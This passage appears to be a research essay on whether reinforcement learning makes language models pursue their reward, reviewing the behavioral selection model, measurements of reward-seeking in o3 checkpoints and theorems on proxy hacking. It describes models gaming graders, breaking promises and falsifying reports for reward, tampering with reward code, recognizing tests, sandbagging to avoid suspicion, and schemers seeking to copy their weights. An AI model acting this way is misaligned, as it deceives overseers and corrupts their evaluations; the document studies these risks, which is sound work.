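Excluding planners from the claim doesn't fully answer the objection, because model-free training can produce a policy that adapts as a planner would. But a network that receives no input can't adapt this way. If it is trained to choose between two levers and the left one usually pays out, it learns to pull left. It keeps pulling left even if an experimenter switches the payouts to the right lever after training.

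Suppose the network receives its past pulls and payouts as input, and the levers sometimes swap during training. The same algorithm can produce a network that changes levers after a run of failures, even after its weights are fixed. If the good lever pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, each failure multiplies the odds that the levers have swapped by nine. Starting from a 1% chance of a swap, two failures raise the chance to 45%, and a third raises it to about 88%. A network that has learned to maximize its payouts will change levers after the third failure.

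Unlike the other network, which only repeats a habit, this one pursues the payouts it can see. Those payouts always matched the reward during training, so training did not determine what the network would do if the two differed. The same is true of a coding agent that reads its test results and tries again.

### Models that already know about reward

The other main objection comes from Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, before other goals formed. But at that stage the system would not yet know that reward existed. People likewise become attached to friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

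The order is the opposite for language models, which have already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking when reinforcement learning starts. Some of their early attempts may therefore include thoughts about what the grader rewards, and training will strengthen those thoughts if they tend to come before a high score. The pizza example then counts against Turner's conclusion, because the thoughts about reward are present from the start.

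In December 2025, Turner withdrew the argument about timing for this reason. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and his other reasons also concern language models. A model may have learned the stereotype that smart AI systems seek reward, and may behave that way once it regards itself as a smart AI system. It also seems easier than he expected to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

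He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning, without such instructions or demonstrations, will not produce a reward optimizer. To be a counterexample, a system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

### The behavioral selection model

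A language model may start with some thoughts about reward and many other thoughts that also lead to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to work out which thoughts training will strengthen most.

The model's "cognitive patterns" are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's behavior would change without it, and training selects a pattern by increasing that influence. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favors actions that the AI believes will cause a particular outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris use this description to help predict behavior, and they don't claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and goals.

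Their example is a coding agent whose reward for each episode is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. They trace what follows from the agent's actions:

1. The agent's code determines how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
2. These two numbers add up to the reward.
3. The reward strengthens the patterns that led to the code, which gives them more influence when the company deploys the agent.
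4. That influence affects what happens in the world after deployment.

We judge how strongly training selects a motivation by working out what an agent with that motivation would do, then following these steps to see how much those actions strengthen the motivation. Suppose a version of the date task has ten tests, one of which expects the wrong weekday. The reward model gives up to 5 points and overrates explanations that sound confident. An agent that is good at pursuing its aims might score as follows, using these invented figures.

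| What the agent aims at | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date function that works | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Passing every test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| A high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Power after deployment | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Working code, passing faulty tests and sounding confident | 10 | 5 | 15 |

For some aims, whether training strengthens them depends on what the agent can do. For example, an agent might aim to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it can do that only by writing high-scoring code, training will strengthen the aim. If it can edit the log, it may do so without changing the reward that training uses, and then training won't strengthen the aim.

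### Three kinds of motivation with the highest score

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "fitness-seeker" for an agent that aims at being selected, or at something that leads to selection almost directly, such as reward. The best-known example is a reward-seeker, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that other kinds are about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, reinforcement learning often strengthens an action according to the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less, and an agent might care only about that sum for its current action. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action has the same sum. This agent would therefore behave in training just like one that cares about the whole episode. It might be safer, because an agent could hardly seize power with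 a single action.

An agent might instead aim to influence what the AI does after deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could try to distinguish such an influence-seeker from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the behavior away, while an influence-seeker would refuse so that it stays in use.

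"Schemers", in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, have goals that being selected in training would help them achieve. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run would benefit from power after deployment, so it has a reason to score well in training. Almost any long-term goal could give an agent the same reason. A schemer may score slightly below the maximum if it gives up reward for another advantage, such as a chance to copy its weights to an outside computer. It would mostly act like a proxy maximizer during training, but it would stop once a high score no longer served its goal.

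The remaining kind is a patchwork of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an "optimal kludge". The agent in the last row of the table has one. Some drives affect behavior only in certain situations. For example, a drive to pass faulty tests makes a difference only when a test is faulty. Other drives may be active only in certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from research at Anthropic that had a drive to reward hack when it was coding but behaved well in chat. A drive can even be a fixed habit or a rule followed regardless of consequences.

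### How a patchwork can match a maximizer

A patchwork can earn as much reward in training as a maximizer without any part of it aiming at the proxy. In the table, the drive to write working code leads to code that passes nine tests, the drive to pass faulty tests adds a special case for the tenth, and the drive to sound confident earns the extra points from the reward model. None of these drives refers to the total reward, so even the highest possible training score would be no evidence that a policy aims at its reward. Even without that aim, the policy would give users a function that is wrong about one date, along with a confident explanation.

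The difference would matter in a new situation, such as if the agent found it could edit the file that holds its grades. An agent that aims at reward has a reason to edit the file, while the patchwork in the table has no drive that clearly applies. Other patchworks might be more dangerous. Mallen and Shlegeris think some could lead an AI to take over the world if it got the opportunity, while others would leave it behaving much as it did in training.

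An agent with the intended motivation earns only 12 in the table because the reward is flawed. Developers could close the gap by correcting the faulty test and improving the reward model. They could also use "inoculation prompting", which changes the instructions during training to match what the reward encourages. If the instructions said to pass every test, even a faulty one, an agent that follows instructions would pass the tenth test too. Without such changes, a mostly well-intentioned agent might acquire a few bad habits that earn the missing points.

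### General aims and narrow habits

The main reason to expect a general aim such as reward-seeking is that it works in new environments. A patchwork of specialized habits has none suited to a task unlike those in earlier training. If the model can still work out what the grader will reward, reasoning about the grader will succeed, and training will strengthen that reasoning. In 2022, Turner raised the similar possibility that a broad range of tasks could all reinforce thoughts about reward, while only a few would reinforce each specialized habit.

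Training most strongly reinforces what a policy already does often, but a rough calculation shows how much the number of environments could also matter. Suppose that reasoning about the grader appears in one attempt in a thousand in every environment, and that each environment has its own useful habit, which appears in 5% of attempts there. Suppose also that both beat the average reward by the same margin. Each habit is reinforced only in its own environment, but reasoning about the grader is reinforced in all of them, if it carries over perfectly. With 10 environments, it gets a fifth as much total reinforcement as a habit. With 50 they get the same amount, and with 100 it gets twice as much. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer at the start, it would need 500 environments to match a habit.

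*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models this idea in more mathematical detail. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. Practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones, and either approach could eventually reach perfect performance. In simulations, the starting frequency that reward-seeking needed in order to win fell as the number of environments grew, in a nearly straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales.

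The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward starts with a higher average success rate than other skills and carries over between tasks at least as well. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. Readers objected that the model ignores the effort reward-seeking takes, which might not be worthwhile if the agent has to learn each task's own skills anyway. They also pointed out that skills such as arithmetic carry over well between tasks, so more varied training may favor general skills without favoring an interest in reward.

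There are also reasons to expect a patchwork of habits. A policy can answer faster by using a habit that fits the situation than by first working out what the grader wants, and Mallen and Shlegeris add that habits may be more reliable. This doesn't rule out a general aim, because a reward-seeker could also rely on habits most of the time if it could detect when to override them.

Training may also use too few kinds of reward to require a general aim. If a developer uses only tests and one fixed reward model, a policy with a separate drive for each may earn nearly all the available reward, even across thousands of tasks.

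Habits from pretraining are another reason a policy may not aim at the proxy, since the most frequent habits get the most reinforcement. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries at the start. This effect could also favor reward-seeking if the model often reasons about graders before reinforcement learning begins.

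A single goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate drives, which favors reward-seekers and schemers over models with a mix of drives. Schemers might be favored over reward-seekers because there are many more possible long-term goals than forms of reward-seeking, although one reader objected that counting goals means little without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn. But Redwood Research points out that a schemer has to keep track of why it wants a high score and when to stop pursuing it. If training never requires it to stop, it may lose that extra reasoning and become a fitness-seeker. None of these arguments includes a measurement of its effect's size, so we can't use them to determine which motivation is most likely.

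### How far training goes

All three kinds of motivation earn the highest reward, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even dangerously capable AI systems to behave in the highest-scoring way. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying hacks that would have earned more reward, and their behavior stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian updating, where the result depends on both the starting probabilities and the evidence. The next table illustrates this with made-up starting probabilities for three motivations. Light training multiplies the odds of the two highest-reward motivations by 5, and heavy training multiplies them by 100.

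| Motivation | Before training | After light training | After heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | 90% | 64% | 8% |
| Patchwork | 9% | 32% | 83% |
| Reward-seeking | 1% | 4% | 9% |

After light training, the intended motivation is still the most likely, even though it earns less reward. Heavy training makes the intended motivation unlikely, but a patchwork remains nine times as likely as reward-seeking because the two earn the same reward. That ratio would change only if they differed in something other than reward, such as speed or how quickly each improves.

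The order of events can also matter. A model that is penalized early on for a crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Mallen and Shlegeris say that their approach would help little if such accidents mostly determine what a model learns. One reader also pointed out that their approach omits reflection. A capable AI's motivations could change as it thinks about its own goals.

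Developers also test models after training and retrain or reject those that behave badly. This selects against reward-seekers, because an honest test could expose them, and against many patchworks. Schemers and influence-seekers are more likely to pass, since they want the company to deploy them. Repeated retraining can also teach a model to behave well only in tests, or to recognize tests more easily, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may therefore get a model with the intended motivation, or one that has a reason to appear to have it.

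## Do trained models act on what they believe the grader rewards?

Theory doesn't settle whether training produces policies that aim at their reward, so researchers have looked for experimental evidence. High scores can't distinguish a model that aims to help the user from one that aims to satisfy the grader, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user. Experimenters have to create situations where the two aims lead to different actions.

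### Four explanations for one action

Suppose the coding model writes in its reasoning that it needs the tests to pass to get the reward, then hardcodes the five answers in the date task. At least four explanations fit both the remark and the code. The model might be repeating a habit from training, and the remark might have no effect on what it does. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean success, or imitating the way AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It might want the reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Or it might value the reward for its own sake.

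Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that similar behavior can come with very different explanations. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a set of written rules, one of which forbade helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both the original model and the copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. By the end, both gave harmful answers at about the same rate. The copies' reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The same reward had taught both to misbehave, so the copies' arguments about their rules are poor evidence of why they misbehaved.

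Good behavior can be just as hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on tasks where they could score well while failing a hidden safety objective, and found that some apparently safe behavior came from models misunderstanding the task.

An honest test that offers a model reward for doing harm should in principle show whether the model values reward itself or only needs it for another goal. *Some additional thoughts on reward seeking in this model* explains why this fails for one OpenAI model just before its alignment training. Given almost any prompt, the model reasoned at great length about what the situation was really about, including what its developers would want it to think they wanted. Nearly any interpretation of its motives would fit such reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to simplify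 the problem with a minimal task, in which researchers could tell the model that it was being tested for reward hacking, or that gaming the test would be misaligned. The results were still tricky to interpret, because a change in behavior might show only which reading of the situation the model was inclined toward.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Another approach is to change what a model believes about its grader's preferences and measure how much its behavior changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 21, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, uses the size of this effect as its measure of reward-seeking. In the date task, a reward-seeking model would try hard to pass the tests if it believed they determined its reward, and would shift its effort elsewhere if it learned that they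 did not. A policy acting purely from habit would behave the same in both cases.

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize that it is being tested and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. OpenAI reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

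The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as academic papers, news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world where the grader has a particular preference. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents covered only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example to copy.

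Teaching a model a single new belief about what the grader rewards turned out not to be enough to show whether it acts to please the grader. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be doing so because it inferred that users want them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After finetuning on documents about a fictional European law that required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

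To rule this out, they gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants double quotes and the developer wants single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

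Here p is the share of programs with double quotes from the copy that believes the grader wants them, and q is the share from the copy that believes the developer wants them. Using log odds makes changes comparable whether double quotes start out rare or common. A positive gap means that the model favors what it believes the grader wants, and a negative gap means that it favors what it believes the developer wants.

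### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None of the checkpoints had received safety training, so the results describe the model during development, not the finished product.

The researchers used three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, including which quotation marks to use. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. This required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

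On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. We would expect those gaps to grow too if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on short Python problems, but on a set of longer programming exercises the evidence of growth was weak for all three opposing parties.

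Preferring the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers ran another experiment where the grader's preference conflicted with honesty. The model had to complete a coding task using a file-editing tool, but to get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

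| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the opposite belief, the belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

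The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before the finetuning, so the documents did not create that dishonesty. The large change was in the other copy, which became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring task completion. This is good evidence that the checkpoint's behavior depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded than on what it believed its developers wanted, so its honesty could disappear if its beliefs about the grader changed.

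Højmark and colleagues also give an example that needed no finetuning. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In a wider set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at satisfying the grader in 39–42%.

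### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method on models with known targets, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

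They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tasks by editing the test files. For one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's preferred style.

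Other explanations for the o3 trend are harder to rule out. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one, and both almost always recalled the grader's preferences and not the other party's. Part of the growing gap may therefore reflect which facts the model recalled. When the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the average gap still grew, but this left very little data from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% of its responses on each of ten sets of tasks.

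A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the preferences in the prompt, did not show the same trend. Both checkpoints tended to favor the grader's preferences, but the early one often did so more strongly. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint was more reward-seeking in two, the late one in two, and they tied in the last. Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint's extra reasoning about being tested distorted these results. They trust the document method more partly because it finds the increase they expected, which is a weak reason. A better reason is that finetuning leaves no suspicious statement in the prompt for the model to notice.

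The trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. The reply was that fake documents may well stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the false information conflicts with their other knowledge.

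### Evidence from released models

The released version of gpt-oss-120b had a 33-point gap, so this kind of reward-seeking also occurs outside unfinished checkpoints. But the released version of Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points. The documents described an OpenAI grader and OpenAI's leadership, so they may have had less effect on another company's model.

Højmark and colleagues report only prompt-based tests for GPT-5.5, which had gone through safety training. When the conflicting preferences appeared in the user's message, the model favored the grader over the two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, it favored those parties over the grader by 9 and 5 points. Because one label reversed the result, the model may have been responding mainly to the test's apparent purpose.

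Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A reader in the forum discussion quoted further results from the system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being graded, the model showed less of some rewarded behaviors and received less reward, so the representation had some influence on behavior. But the behaviors that declined were mostly habits of style and presentation, and the suppression caused no serious increase in misconduct. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the training environments where Anthropic had studied it.

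These results are evidence that released models represent their graders and sometimes act on that representation. They don't show how often a current model would put a grader's preference ahead of its developers' wishes when something important depended on the choice.

### Tampering with the reward itself

A model that adopts the style its grader rewards might still not interfere with the grader. In the best-known experiment on such interference, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game. In an early task, it could earn reward by flattering users' political views, and in a later one, by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

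Turner cites this experiment to support his prediction that models won't primarily pursue their reward signal, and gives the count as 8 edits in 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives 45 in 32,768, and in 7 of those cases the model also tried to hide the change. Even the higher count is only about 0.14% of trials, so Turner is right that the model almost never tampered, although it had the opportunity every time.

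However, a model that had not gone through the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Learning to game simpler tasks thus made tampering slightly more likely, even though nobody had rewarded tampering. A rate of 0.14% could also matter more during training than in a finished product. In 100,000 training attempts, it would produce about 140 cases of tampering, and if those earned extra reward, training would strengthen the behavior.

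Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behavior in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on reward hacking, including its spread from simple gaming to tampering, as "weakly plausible", a judgment of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. The tampering persisted despite standard countermeasures, but it was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

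### Turner's test for a reward optimizer

Turner's prediction fails if ordinary training produces a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal, including by deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The o3 result nearly meets the condition about ordinary training. The checkpoints came from a real training run at a major company, and the synthetic documents changed the model's beliefs but contained no instructions to obey the grader.

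The late checkpoint's 87% isn't comparable to the 70% threshold because it measures a different choice. Breaking the promise allowed the model to complete the task, so it gave up honesty for reward, not task completion. The style experiments didn't require giving up task completion either, since both styles produced a working program. The odd-number case does pose Turner's choice, because the model tried to satisfy a grader instead of doing what the user asked, but it is one selected transcript. In the wider set of tests, the checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in about 40% of transcripts, which is well below 70%, and not all of those tests posed Turner's choice.

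The o3 result doesn't meet the condition about influencing the signal, because finding out what a grader checks doesn't change what it records. When the checkpoints had access to a command line, they searched for grading scripts in a quarter to a third of samples on the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's two models come closer to meeting that condition, because they learned to edit the tests that determined their reward. But training had directly reinforced those edits, so the models may have been repeating a rewarded action, and nobody has reported giving them Turner's choice across varied tasks. Højmark and colleagues also mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That could count as deceiving the process that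 assigns the reward, but it is a single case and isn't evidence of a 70% preference.

Even if a reward optimizer appears, Turner doubts that reinforcement learning alone will have produced it, since the model may have picked up the idea from text about AI systems that seek reward. One way to prove him wrong would be to use reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer from a model that had never read about AI. Such text does seem to matter. When Anthropic researchers finetuned pretrained models on documents for or against reward hacking, the models' rate of hacking changed, mostly within the first 64 training steps. The o3 checkpoints became more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they had also learned about reward from text, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

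### Sensitivity to a grader without maximization

Turner's prediction therefore still stands, and none of these experiments found a policy that chooses its actions to maximize the proxy. But critics of the Goodhart argument can't assume that trained policies ignore their graders, because at least one production training run made a model considerably more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, enough that it would break a promise.

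The two properties differ in how much the model will give up. A model with only a slight interest in its grader might write single quotes instead of double ones every time, because it gives up nothing by doing so, but it might not break a promise, which requires giving up more. A proxy maximizer would do anything that raised its expected score, including writing useless code or harming the user. To find out how close a model comes to this, researchers would have to repeat the belief experiment while steadily increasing what the model must give up to satisfy the grader, which no experiment so far has done. The motive behind the late checkpoint's behavior is also unknown, because the method doesn't distinguish between valuing reward, needing it for some other goal, and having a narrower drive to please graders in coding tasks.

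One reader of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggested that o3's behavior falls between habit and reward maximization. On this view, o3 would not seize control of its reward signal if it could, but in certain coding contexts it wants to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, so tampering with the tests would count. The reader argued that if this tendency grows, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as true reward optimization.

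Even moderate sensitivity to graders makes safety tests harder to interpret. A model like the late o3 checkpoint would behave honestly in an evaluation if it believed that the evaluators rewarded honesty. The low rates of visible cheating in the newest models could therefore mean that they have become less sensitive to graders, or that they have learned that graders now penalize cheating.

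## Which mathematical results about imperfect proxies assume a maximizer?

Some theorems cited for the Goodhart argument assume a system that maximizes its proxy. No experiment has found such a system, so these theorems may not apply to the systems we have. Other theorems, about selection among outputs or the path that training takes, assume much less and could support the argument even if no system ever aims at its proxy.

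### When a proxy can be gamed at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward:

$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

Here J is the total reward a policy earns on average. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one of the eight possible sets of cleaned rooms above another that the owner prefers.

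This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which gives it 0.5 on both measures. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, so it scores only 0.4 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize freely, a proxy avoids such reversals only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This remains true even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. Language models assign probabilities to their outputs, so we should expect practically every proxy used to train them to be hackable.

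The theorem doesn't assume a maximizer. Optimization can be any search that tends to move toward higher proxy scores. But the conclusion is correspondingly weak, because it shows only that a reversal exists, not that training will reach it or that it would do much damage. In the paper's words, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition even counts reversals that nobody would worry about, such as a robot washing dishes when it could have solved climate change.

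### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the optimization. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, these attributes compete for resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. The paper proves that if optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. At any other point, the system could still raise the proxy by moving resources away from an omitted attribute, so it would not have settled there.

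The harm this does depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Suppose a software team has 100 hours to divide between features, which its proxy measures, and security, which the proxy omits. Let the true value be the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. The team starts with 10 hours on each and leaves 80 unused.

| Hours on features | Hours on security | True value |
|---|---|---|
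| 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Putting the unused hours into features is a large improvement. After that, the proxy can rise only if the team takes hours from security. Full optimization leaves the team about where it started if security can't fall below 1 hour, and loses half the original value if security can fall to 0.1 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalizes this. Under conditions that include diminishing returns, optimization will push true value below any level you choose if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

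These theorems require the optimization to run to its end, but the policy doesn't have to do the optimizing. A training process that kept shifting hours toward features would reach the same result. If it stopped early, the result would depend on the order of the steps. In the table, stopping at 90 hours gives the best outcome, but a process that cut security before using the idle hours could do harm from the start.

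A small error in a proxy reward can make the policy that maximizes it fail at the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state with no value in itself on its way to a goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent can get 5 per step by staying there, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward never reaches the goal. The theorem is about that policy, whereas one that got stuck in only a tenth of its runs would lose only about a tenth of the true reward. Training would probably make it get stuck more often, though, since staying there raises its proxy reward.

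### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Neither of these papers follows a policy through training, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by treating each policy as a point. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's reward depends only on how far it lies in that direction.

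Suppose training always moves the policy in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. The policy moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the solid, then slides along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, true reward rises until the policy reaches the face, but it may fall as the policy slides along it.

For example, suppose the angle between the two rewards is 60°, and scale each reward so that moving one unit in its own direction raises it by 1. The policy moves 2 units in the proxy's direction before hitting a face, which raises the proxy by 2 and the true reward by 2 × cos 60° = 1. The best direction for the proxy along the face might be 60° from the proxy and 120° from the true reward. Each further unit then raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. After 3 more units, the proxy is 3.5 above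 its starting value and the true reward is 0.5 below its own.

Training can avoid the fall if it stops in time. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. With the scaling used here, their rule stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. Until then, the policy moves in a direction that increases reward under every reward function within θ of the proxy, including the true one. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87. Training continues through the first stretch, which gains 1 per unit, and stops at the peak because the second stretch gains only 0.5. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.34 and continue into the decline.

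In experiments on small artificial environments such as grids and trees, true reward fell from a peak in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops when any reward function within the limit might start to fall, even if the true one would have kept rising.

This result applies directly to partly optimized policies and assumes only that training moves the policy toward higher scores. It also explains why more optimization is riskier. The proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, so later stretches point further from the proxy's direction and are more likely to reduce true reward. The measured curves for language models have the same general shape, but nobody has shown that this is the cause, and nobody knows the angle between a chatbot's reward and what people want.

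### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Developers more often try to limit the damage with a penalty on KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that whether such a penalty can work depends on how quickly errors in the proxy become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

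Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur in one output in a trillion. A new policy could produce these outputs with a total probability of 0.0001 and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is

$$0.0001\,\log\frac{0.0001}{10^{-12}} + 0.9999\,\log\frac{0.9999}{1-10^{-12}} \;\approx\; 0.0017 \text{ nats}$$

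Picking the better of two samples, the weakest form of best-of-n, already produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the outputs with huge errors are no better than average, the true value doesn't rise at all. The policy can get the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.0000024 nats by giving errors above a billion a probability of one in 10 million. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

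This is impossible when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), putting the same probability of 0.0001 on errors above a million would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats. When the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. The example of the 100 programs, with normal errors, is one such case.

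The paper's title uses "catastrophic" to mean that optimizing the proxy brings no improvement over the original model, so the word overstates the result. In the heavy-tailed example, 99.99% of outputs follow the same distribution as before, so users would hardly notice a difference.

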